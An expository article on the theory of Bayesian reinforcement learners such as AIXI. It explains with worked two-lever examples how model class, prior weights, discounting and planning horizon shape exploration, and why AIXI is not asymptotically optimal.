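# How model class, prior, discounting and horizon shape a Bayesian reinforcement learner, and why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal

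## The Bayesian agent and the choices that define it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to collect reward by trial and error. The agent starts without knowing how its environment responds to its actions. After each action, it receives some data and a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. A Bayesian reinforcement learner assigns a probability to each environment on a list of possible ones, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under them.

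The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its list contains every environment that a computer program could generate. No real machine can run AIXI, but it serves as a mathematical model of what an ideal learner would do with unlimited computation. Even given enough time, such a learner does not always come to act as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start, although for some years it seemed plausible that it would. The reasons for this, and which agents do better, depend on four choices that go into any Bayesian agent: the list of environments, the weights, the discount on future reward and how far ahead the agent looks.

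### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

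The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps each history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment ν gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The true environment μ is the one the agent is actually in.

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next step (a Markov decision process), and often also that the agent can get back to any situation it has left. The general theory drops both assumptions. An environment may depend on the entire history, hide most of its state, change its behaviour after a million steps, or contain a trap, a part that the agent cannot leave once it has entered.

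Leike assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are only finitely many actions and percepts, and that the true environment is on the agent's list. The last assumption gets weaker as the list grows. If the list contains all computable environments, the assumption is just that the world is computable.

### The mixture and its weights

Call the list of environments the model class M. Before it has seen anything, the agent gives each environment ν in M a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to at most 1. After a history h they have become posterior weights w(ν | h). To predict the next percept e after an action a, the agent averages the predictions of all its environments:

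ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all ν in M.

This average, ξ, is called the mixture. It is also formally an environment, since it assigns probabilities to the next percept given a history and an action.

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule revises the weights. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of agents of this type, write the revision as a single multiplication:

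new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a).

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero and stays there. If every environment on the list gave the percept the same probability, the weights don't change.

### Value, and the agent that maximises it

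A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, so the agent discounts. It multiplies the reward at step k by a discount weight γₖ, where the weights are non-negative and have a finite sum. Write Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … for the discount weight still unspent at step t. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …

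Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step t, so values at step 10 and step 10 million are comparable. The most common scheme is geometric discounting, where γₖ is the k-th power of a constant γ below 1. The value then simplifies to (1 − γ) times the expectation of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, and a policy that receives a reward of 1/2 at every step has value 1/2.

V∗(ν, h) denotes the highest value that any policy can reach in ν from h. An agent that knew μ would follow a policy with value V∗(μ, h). The Bayesian agent does not know μ, so it uses the mixture ξ instead. This Bayes-optimal agent, AIξ for short, follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. In principle, it finds this policy by searching a tree of possible futures. It chooses the branch with the highest value at each of its own moves and averages over the possible percepts at each of the environment's moves,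 using their probabilities under ξ. Along each branch, it updates the mixture weights as if it had seen the percepts on that branch.

When evaluating a plan, the agent accounts for what it would learn by carrying it out, and it has no separate exploration rule. It experiments only if it calculates that doing so gives the highest expected discounted reward.

### A worked example

In this example, a Bayesian agent chooses between two levers and considers three possible environments. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2 in all three. The environments differ only in the right lever, which always gives 1 in the rich environment, always gives 0 in the barren one, and gives 1 or 0 with equal probability in the coin environment. The agent's prior weights are 0.2 for rich, 0.5 for barren and 0.3 for coin, and it discounts rewards geometrically with γ = 0.9.

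Suppose the agent pulls the right lever. The mixture gives a payment of 1 the probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, and a payment of 0 the remaining 0.65. Bayes' rule then gives these weights:

| Environment | Prior weight | Chance that the right lever pays 1 | Weight after a 1 | Weight after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.20 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Barren | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Coin | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

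The right lever gives an average reward of 0.35 and the left lever 0.5, so an agent that considered only the next reward would not pull the right lever. But pulling it also gives the agent information. A reward of 1 rules out the barren environment, the only one in which the right lever is worse than the left, and a reward of 0 rules out the rich environment, the only one in which it is better. So the best plan that starts with the right lever is to keep pulling it after a 1 and return permanently to the left lever after a 0.

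The value of a fixed plan under ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. In the rich environment this plan earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1. In the coin environment both levers average 1/2, so its value is 1/2. In the barren environment it earns nothing at the first step and 1/2 from then on, which comes to 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. Altogether:

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.575.

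Staying on the left is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. (Had someone told it in advance which environment it was in, it could have expected 0.6. The missing 0.025 is the price of having to find out.)

Behind these numbers is a simple rule. Compared with staying on the left, the experiment gains 1/2 in the rich environment and loses (1 − γ)/2 in the barren one, half a reward at a single step. So the agent experiments exactly when

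w(rich) > (1 − γ) × w(barren),

which at γ = 0.9 means that the rich environment must have more than a tenth of the weight of the barren one.

If the prior weights are instead 0.03, 0.67 and 0.30, the experiment is worth 0.03 + 0.3015 + 0.15 = 0.4815, less than 0.5, so the agent stays on the left. The left lever gives 1/2 in every environment on the list, so the reward provides no evidence and the weights do not change. The agent therefore repeats the same calculation at every step and stays on the left forever. If the true environment is the rich one, the agent collects 1/2 at every step even though 1 is available.

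The agent expects 1/2 and gets 1/2, so its predictions never fail. In general, a Bayesian agent comes to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it leaves untried. Its calculations are also correct, since the left lever had the higher expected value given those weights. Bayes-optimal agents do explore when exploring is Bayes-optimal, and Leike warns against treating them as pure exploiters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for AIXI, an exploratory action counts as a high-reward action as long as the agent expects the information to be useful, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. But that certainty depends on the agent's own weights, which can be badly wrong about a lever it has never pulled.

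### The four choices

The levers are enough to show what each of the four choices does.

The model class determines what the agent can learn. If it leaves out the rich environment, the agent can never come to expect a steady reward of 1 from the right lever, however many times it receives that reward. The prior weights determine which possibilities are worth giving up reward to check. Lowering the rich environment's weight from 0.2 to 0.03 was enough to stop the agent from experimenting. The discount function determines how much a later gain counts against a loss now. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the rich environment needs only a hundredth of the barren one's weight to make the right lever worth trying, so the agent pulls it even with the pessimistic weights.

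The planning horizon is the number of steps that the agent's search covers, and gains beyond it don't enter the comparison. With the first set of weights and γ = 0.9, the right lever loses 0.35 to 0.5 in total discounted reward over one step and 0.89 to 0.95 over two, but wins 1.376 to 1.355 over three. An agent that searches only two steps ahead would never find the experiment worthwhile, even though its weights and discount function favour it. The ideal agent of the theory searches without limit, so only its discount function limits the influence of later gains, but any agent built in practice is also limited by its planning horizon.

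### AIXI

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose model class is as large as computability allows and whose prior gives more weight to simpler models.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other when given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine print x and stop. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the complexity of its number in a fixed list of all programs that define environments.

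AIXI gives each environment a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν). Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 starts with 1,024 times the weight of one of complexity 20. A prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment is called universal, and this is the standard one. (Strictly, the class is a little wider than the computable environments. It also takes in rules whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and whose probabilities may add up to less than 1.)

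Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) builds the same mixture directly from programs. Each program that maps actions to percepts is a hypothesis about the world, and a program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the probability of generating it by tossing a coin for each bit. As the history grows, the agent discards every program that would have produced different percepts and plans with the rest.

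Even with the class and the weights settled in this way, the agent still depends on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of prior. Leike proves that an unlucky or hostile choice can make AIXI behave as badly as one likes. Hutter had thought this dependence slight, writing that the "only nontrivial dependence is on the horizon function", meaning how many future steps count. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, now use "AIXI" more broadly, for the Bayes-optimal agent over any countable class with any positive prior.

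Genewein and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, specify that AIXI is optimal on average. No agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. That follows more or less from the definition of AIXI, but it does not guarantee that AIXI does well in any particular environment. The agent stuck on the left lever does badly even though it too maximises expected reward under its own prior.

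### What it would mean to succeed in the end

A stricter test looks at the true environment. Define the optimality gap after a history h as

V∗(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h),

the best value available from here on minus the value of what the agent will in fact do. Both terms start from the history that the agent itself has produced, so losses already suffered do not count. An agent that passes this test has a gap that shrinks away in every environment of a class, whichever of them turns out to be true. No agent can have a gap of zero from the outset in all of them, since it has to find out where it is.

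"Shrinks away" can mean several things. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version for deterministic environments, and Leike sets out the versions for environments with chance in them:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the gap tends to 0.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap tends to 0.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the average of the gaps over steps 1 to n tends to 0 as n grows.

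The strong version implies the other two, neither of which implies the other. Kim and Lee use a relaxed form of the strong version, which requires only that the gap eventually stay within a fixed tolerance ε.

An agent can be weakly optimal in an environment without being strongly optimal there. Suppose γ is again 0.9 and an agent in the barren environment, where the right lever gives no reward, pulls that lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the left lever otherwise. Each right pull loses a reward of 0.5 at a step that carries a tenth of the discount weight, so the gap at that step is at least 0.05. This happens at every power of two, so the gap does not tend to 0 and the agent is not strongly optimal. Each right pull also lowers the value at earlier steps, by 0.045 one step before, 0.0405 two steps before, and so on, but it adds no more than 0.5 in total to the sum of the gaps.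 By step 1,024 the agent has made 11 right pulls, so the gaps so far add up to at most about 5.5 and their average is roughly 0.005. By step 1,048,576 it has made 21, and the average is about 0.00001. The average gap tends to 0, so the agent is weakly optimal in this environment.

It also fails the in-mean test, because nothing is random and the expected gap therefore equals the actual gap. An agent that randomizes can pass the in-mean test and still fail the strong test. Suppose that at each step t it starts a pair of pulls on the right lever with probability 1/t, and that it always completes a pair it has started. The probability that it is halfway through a pair tends to zero, and so does the expected gap. But the probabilities 1/t sum to infinity, so the agent almost surely starts infinitely many pairs, and the gap is at least 0.05 halfway through each of them.

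Weak asymptotic optimality lets an agent err infinitely often, as long as the errors take up a vanishing fraction of its time. This may seem too lenient, but Lattimore and Hutter argue that an agent must be free to make such errors to learn the true environment at all. An environment can change late, and only an agent that keeps checking will notice.

Hutter hoped that AIXI would meet a standard of this kind. The main claim of the 2003 paper is "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and he reasoned by analogy with prediction. When the only task is prediction, a mixture over all computable sources converges quickly on the true probabilities, and its losses are close to the best possible. AIXI's mixture also converges on the true environment along the history that the agent produces, so he hoped that its actions would converge on the right ones. But he acknowledged that convergence of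 the predictions is not sufficient for convergence of the behaviour.

Lattimore and Hutter report that this work led to the conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a conjecture about the strong version, but Hutter's own paper with Lattimore is the better source, and refuting the weak version also refutes the strong one.) Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The agent at the two levers got stuck because of an unlucky prior, and with the first set of weights it would have found the best lever in all three environments. But Orseau's result means that, whatever its fixed prior, no Bayes-optimal agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal over the class of all computable environments.

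## The model class

When the model class contains the true environment, the agent is guaranteed to learn the value of the policy it follows, but not the value of actions it doesn't take. It can therefore still behave badly, as did the agent that stayed stuck on the left lever even though its model class included the rich environment.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Leike proves this guarantee for every environment μ in the model class and every policy π. If h is the history that π produces in μ, then as h grows,

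V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1.

So the value that the agent calculates for π from its mixture approaches the value that π really has. This property is on-policy value convergence, where "on-policy" means that it concerns only the histories that the agent's own policy produces. (Hutter had earlier proved a weaker version, in which only the expected difference tends to 0.)

The proof starts from the fact that w(μ)·μ is one term of the mixture. The mixture therefore gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. If w(μ) is 0.03, the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's never exceeds 33.3, however long the history. This ratio is a product of one factor per step, so the mixture cannot keep underestimating the probability of what happens. If μ gave every percept a probability just 1% higher than the mixture did, the ratio would exceed 33.3 after 353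 steps.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies, given this bound, that the largest difference between the probabilities ξ and μ assign to any event tends to 0 with probability 1. This includes events that concern the whole infinite future. A policy's value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two distributions differ by at most δ on every event, the policy's values under them also differ by at most δ. The difference between the policy's values under ξ and μ therefore tends to 0 too.

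The agent can value its own policy correctly without finding out which environment it is in, as the agent stuck on the left lever does.

The theorem holds for any policy, provided that the policy the agent evaluates also produces the history. Suppose the true environment is the rich one and the agent starts with the pessimistic weights of 0.03 for rich, 0.67 for barren and 0.30 for coin. The mixture initially gives the policy of always pulling the right lever a value of 0.03 × 1 + 0.67 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.18, although its true value is 1. An agent that followed this policy would raise its estimate to 0.58 after one pull, 0.88 after five and 0.995 after ten. An agent that stays on the left still values the policy at 0.18 after a million steps. The theorem covers both agents, but the second learns only that the left lever pays 1/2.

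### When the true environment is missing

An environment outside the model class has weight zero, and Bayesian updating can never raise it. How much this matters depends on which environments the class contains.

Leaving the true environment out of the model class sometimes does no harm. In an example adapted from Leike, the right lever pays 1 with probability 2/3 until it first pays 0, and then behaves like a fair coin. An agent whose only hypothesis is the fair coin has the wrong model, but with probability 1 the lever eventually pays 0, and after that the agent's predictions are correct. The convergence proof requires only that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment. Including the true environment in the class is the simplest way to ensure this.

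Suppose the right lever gives a reward of 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, and the agent's list contains only the rich, barren and coin environments. If the agent pulls the right lever at steps 1 and 2, the first reward rules out the barren environment and the second rules out the rich one. The coin environment then has weight 1 forever, so the agent regards the two levers as equally good. It could average 3/4 by pulling the right lever at odd steps and the left one at even steps, but no environment on its list could lead it to that policy. Its estimate of its own value also stays wrong. With γ = 0.9, always pulling the right lever is worth about 0.526 before an odd step and 0.474 before an even one, but the agent calculates 0.5 every time.

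Suppose the list is shorter still and contains only the rich and barren environments. A 1 followed by a 0 rules out both, and Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### From short lists to all computable environments

The obvious remedy is a larger class. The table shows four common choices.

| Model class | What the next percept may depend on | What the class leaves out |
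|---|---|---|
| A finite list | Whatever the listed environments specify | Everything else |
| Markov decision processes | The latest observation and action | Hidden states; other agents that learn |
| Computable environments | The whole history, through probabilities that a program can calculate to any precision | Worlds that contain an agent no program can compute |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | The whole history, through probabilities that a program can only approximate from below | The same worlds |

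Markov decision processes are less restrictive than they may look. Leike points out that most Atari games become deterministic Markov decision processes if each percept combines the last four frames of the screen. But a learning agent acts on its whole history, so a world that contains a second learner is generally not a Markov decision process for the first. All finite-state processes with hidden states are computable, and as far as anyone knows, the physical universe is too. Leike thinks so because the current theories of physics are computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

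Even with unlimited computation, a larger class loosens the bound in the convergence proof, 1/w(μ), because the prior weights add up to at most 1 and each new environment takes weight from the others. With equal weights on 100 environments, the ratio of true to predicted probability can reach 100. With equal weights on every possible 6×6 grid made of two types of tile, it can reach 2³⁶, about 69 billion.

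### Two classes in a gridworld

Aslanides and colleagues compared two model classes experimentally in a maze on a 10×10 grid of empty tiles and walls. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. Stepping onto an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It senses only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so it cannot tell the dispenser from an empty tile until it receives the reward of 100. The best policy is to go to the dispenser and stay there, for an average reward of about 75 per step.

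No computer can search all possible futures, so the agent sampled 600 of them before each action, each 6 steps deep. The discount factor was 0.99, the prior was uniform, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

The first class contains one environment for each possible location of the dispenser, 100 in all. (The software leaves out tiles with walls, so the true number is somewhat smaller.) The agent knows the layout of the maze, the payment probability and the fact that there is exactly one dispenser. With 100 equally likely locations, a visit to a tile that yields no payment cuts that tile's weight from 0.01 to about 0.0025 and raises each of the others to about 0.0101. The agent therefore has a growing incentive to try unvisited tiles. The first payment reduces the weight of every other location to zero.

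The second class, the Dirichlet class, gives each tile its own probability distribution over tile types. The agent then has to learn the layout of the maze as well as the number of dispensers, their locations and how often they give reward. Enumerating all such mazes would be infeasible, but updating the separate distributions takes no more work in a large grid than in a small one.

The agent explored considerably more of the maze with the Dirichlet class, although with either class it had practically stopped exploring by about step 150. With the location class, one reward proves that all the other tiles are empty, so the agent stays where it is, whereas with the Dirichlet class a reward proves nothing about untried tiles, so the agent may leave a dispenser it has found to look for a better one. A small class whose assumptions are true can thus let the agent learn about actions it has never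 taken, which on-policy convergence alone does not do.

The sources disagree about reward. Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent does significantly better with the Dirichlet class, because it has more to learn and is less likely to get stuck. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the master's thesis that introduced the software, reports that the Dirichlet agent gets the lower average reward, because it knows less at the start and keeps exploring after it has found the only dispenser. Both experiments used a 10×10 grid with one dispenser that gave reward with probability 0.75, so those settings do not explain the difference, though the mazes may have differed.

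The explanation in the thesis is more natural for a grid with only one dispenser, since an agent that leaves it can find nothing better. The location class could still do worse if its agent often failed to reach the dispenser, which is possible with a search only 6 steps deep. The effect on exploration seems well supported, but these experiments don't settle which class earns more reward.

More exploration may still not be enough. In a 20×20 grid with more than one dispenser, the agent with the Dirichlet class explored much of the maze, but then settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part and never found a better one near the top.

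### Missing probability

Moving from mazes to all computable environments adds a complication, because a program may never output the next percept. Suppose a program tosses two coins to choose the next percept. If the first coin lands heads, it outputs 1. If the first lands tails and the second heads, it outputs 0. If both land tails, it loops forever. The probability of a 1 is then 1/2 and that of a 0 is 1/4, and with the remaining probability of 1/4 the program outputs nothing. A rule whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 in this way is a semimeasure, and the missing probability is its semimeasure loss.

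*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, for the same reason that none can determine which programs halt. A mixture that a program can approximate must therefore also include programs that don't define proper probabilities. This is why AIXI's class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures. For each of these, a program can compute ever-higher lower bounds on each probability, but it can't determine how close the bounds are.

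The agent then needs a way to value a future in which no percept arrives. The usual formula adds up the rewards that arrive, weighted by their probabilities, so the missing probability contributes nothing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to moving permanently into a state where the reward is always 0.

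This makes the zero point of the reward scale important. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally does not change which policy is best, but it can when the agent can die, because death is worth 0 on either scale. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 at every step and certain death. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first option is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers to live. On a scale from −1 to 0, that option is worth −0.5, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids death on the first scale and seeks it on the second.

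Bayesian updating also makes a surviving agent more confident that it is safe. Suppose a safe environment and a deadly one agree on the relative probabilities of the percepts, but the deadly one has a semimeasure loss of 1/4 at every step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio of the deadly environment's weight to the safe one's by 3/4. After the agent survives ten steps, the ratio is about 6% of its starting value, even if the deadly environment is the true one.

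Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program that loops forever has just stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance: it could belong to any continuation at all, so a semimeasure stands for a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing part. The agent values a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. (The technical name for this worst-case expectation is the Choquet integral.)

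If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so the two readings give every policy the same value. They differ on other reward scales. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives reward 1, and action 2 gives reward 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The reward at step t has discount weight 2^(−t), and there are no other rewards. Always taking action 1 has value 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, because the agent receives the reward at step t only with probability 2^(−t). On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers it to always taking action 1. On a scale from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives reward −1 forever, so an agent that reads the loss as ignorance has no reason to seek it out.

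The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. A program can approximate the resulting values from below under fairly mild conditions, whereas on the death reading this can fail if some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. A third option is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which would turn the 1/2 and 1/4 of the coin-tossing program into 2/3 and 1/3, but Wyeth and Hutter see no uniquely correct way to do that.

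### Worlds that contain other agents

Even the largest of these classes excludes environments that contain another AIXI. No program can compute AIXI's actions, so an environment that includes them is not computable either. When two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment. Each agent's environment is therefore outside its model class, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

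Game theorists had met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The result requires each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for that class.

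*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how fragile small solutions are. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. One small class consists of the policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent from this class will cooperate until a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever, which is again a policy in the class. If the class also contains tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be to defect and later return to cooperation, and no policy in the class does that unless the opponent defects first. Enlarging the class tends to require a cleverer best reply, which is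 again outside the class.

Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p, and the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself query the oracle, even about its own output, so it could look up which output it is more likely to give and then give the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such queries at random. If it answers yes or no with probability 1/2 each, the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither answer is wrong.

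The oracle also removes the missing probability. For the coin-tossing program, it must answer yes whenever p is below 1/2 and no whenever p is above 3/4, but either answer is allowed in between. If it switches from yes to no at 0.6, then a 1 has probability 0.6 and a 0 has probability 0.4. Every program thus becomes a proper environment, and the class of all these environments contains its own mixture. To find an optimal action, an agent asks the oracle which of two actions has the higher value, and accepts a random answer if they are tied. A program with access to the oracle can therefore carry out the Bayes-optimal policy, so a world full of such agents is in each agent's model class.

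No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues construct an oracle that is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answers, though there is no way to tell how close the guesses are at any point. The program builds a table of approximate answers in stages. At each stage it adds a query and adjusts the earlier answers by ever smaller amounts, and it backtracks whenever it cannot extend the table consistently. It returns to any given stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

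The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result follows for Bayesian agents with this class. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of strategies. The 2025 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier one, does both. The earlier paper had required players to know that their opponents are Bayesian, but the 2025 paper shows that this is unnecessary. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who know the game and care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

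This is surprising, because a Bayes-optimal player has a reason to randomise only if both actions have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that tiny random changes to the rewards destroy such ties, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle has enough influence over the mixture to make the two values exactly equal. John Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply either. It assumes that for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that always takes actions to which the random policy assigns more than some fixed probability. The reflective class contains a random policy that takes a different action from the first program on a list at step 1, from the second at step 2, and so on, so no deterministic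 policy in the class can match it throughout.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that model themselves as part of the world. Their hypotheses are complete universes, so they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about agents that resemble it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. With reflective oracles, these agents too can have a grain of truth in a class that includes all computable universes.

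In all these constructions, every agent can consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in the real world, but they think it is more reasonable for a single agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

A grain of truth also does not guarantee that a Bayesian agent acts well if it has to learn both the game and its opponents' strategies. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. Both agents are Bayes-optimal and have the true environment in their model class. But neither ever departs from its current policy, because its prior gives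 so much weight to environments in which doing so leads to zero reward forever.

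## The prior weights

Some priors over the class of all computable environments also keep an agent from ever trying a new action, as the priors of the last two agents do. An unlucky choice of universal Turing machine is enough to give AIXI such a prior. This choice is nearly harmless for prediction, so for a long time it seemed harmless for AIXI too.

### Prediction and the choice of machine

The predictor inside AIXI is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It weights and discards programs as AIXI does, but it only predicts the next bit and takes no actions.

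Suppose a 30-bit program prints an endless binary sequence, and the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. Whenever it guesses wrong, at most half of the remaining weight was behind the right bit, and the predictor discards the rest. It never discards the 30-bit program, so the remaining weight can't fall below that program's own weight, 2^(−30). The predictor therefore makes at most 30 errors, however long it runs.

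On another universal machine the shortest program for the sequence may be longer. But any universal machine can run the programs of any other if a compiler, a fixed program that translates between the two, comes first. If the compiler takes 100 bits, the bound rises from 30 errors to 130. The compiler is the same for every sequence, so changing the machine changes the bound only by a constant. This is the invariance theorem. For probabilities it takes the form

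c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x) for every string x,

where M_U and M_V are the universal priors of two machines and c and C are positive constants. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), this is why algorithmic information theorists have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all of them.

The constants can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million coin tosses and builds a machine that prints s when its program is a single 0. If a program starts with 1, the machine removes the 1 and runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2, while the ordinary machine gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). A predictor that uses the new machine still recovers soon, because the first bit that differs from s eliminates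 the one-bit program, and every program for the ordinary machine is only one bit longer on the new one.

An agent may never receive that corrective bit. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so every program that predicts wrongly eventually loses its weight. But a program that is wrong only about actions the agent never takes keeps its weight forever, as with the two levers. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) draws the same contrast for simpler learners: a prior's influence usually fades in passive learning, but a learner that wrongly rules out an action gets no data that could correct the mistake.

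### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how to construct, for any computable policy π, however foolish, a universal prior under which AIXI follows π as long as π is expected to earn more than some small amount ε.

The construction starts from any universal mixture ξ and adds one environment, ν. As long as all of the agent's actions agree with π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. From the first deviation on, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, a condition that Leike and Hutter call hell. A program can compute π and can approximate ξ from below, so ν belongs to AIXI's model class. The new mixture is

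ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight, so ξ′ is still universal. (The two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. After any such history, ν has posterior weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).

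Now compare the available actions after a history h. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so it has that value under ξ′ too. Any other action leads to a value of 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Hence

- value of following π: V(π, ξ, h), which exceeds ε by assumption;
- value of any other action: at most 0 × 1/(1 + ε) + 1 × ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The action π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one. The agent takes it, receives a percept that ν and ξ predicted equally well, and makes the same comparison at the next step.

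With ε = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.05, and the posterior weights are 0.909 and 0.091. A deviation has a value of at most 0.091, even if the agent is otherwise sure that it would lead to a reward of 1 forever. So the agent follows π whenever ξ gives π a value above 0.1.

The same construction works for the two levers. With the first set of weights, the agent tried the right lever because doing so was worth 0.575 and staying on the left was worth only 0.5. Now suppose we add a hell environment with ε = 0.1 for the policy π of always pulling the left lever. Trying the right lever is then worth 0.091 × 0.575, or about 0.05, so the agent stays on the left. The hell environment still has a weight of 0.909 after a million pulls of the left lever.

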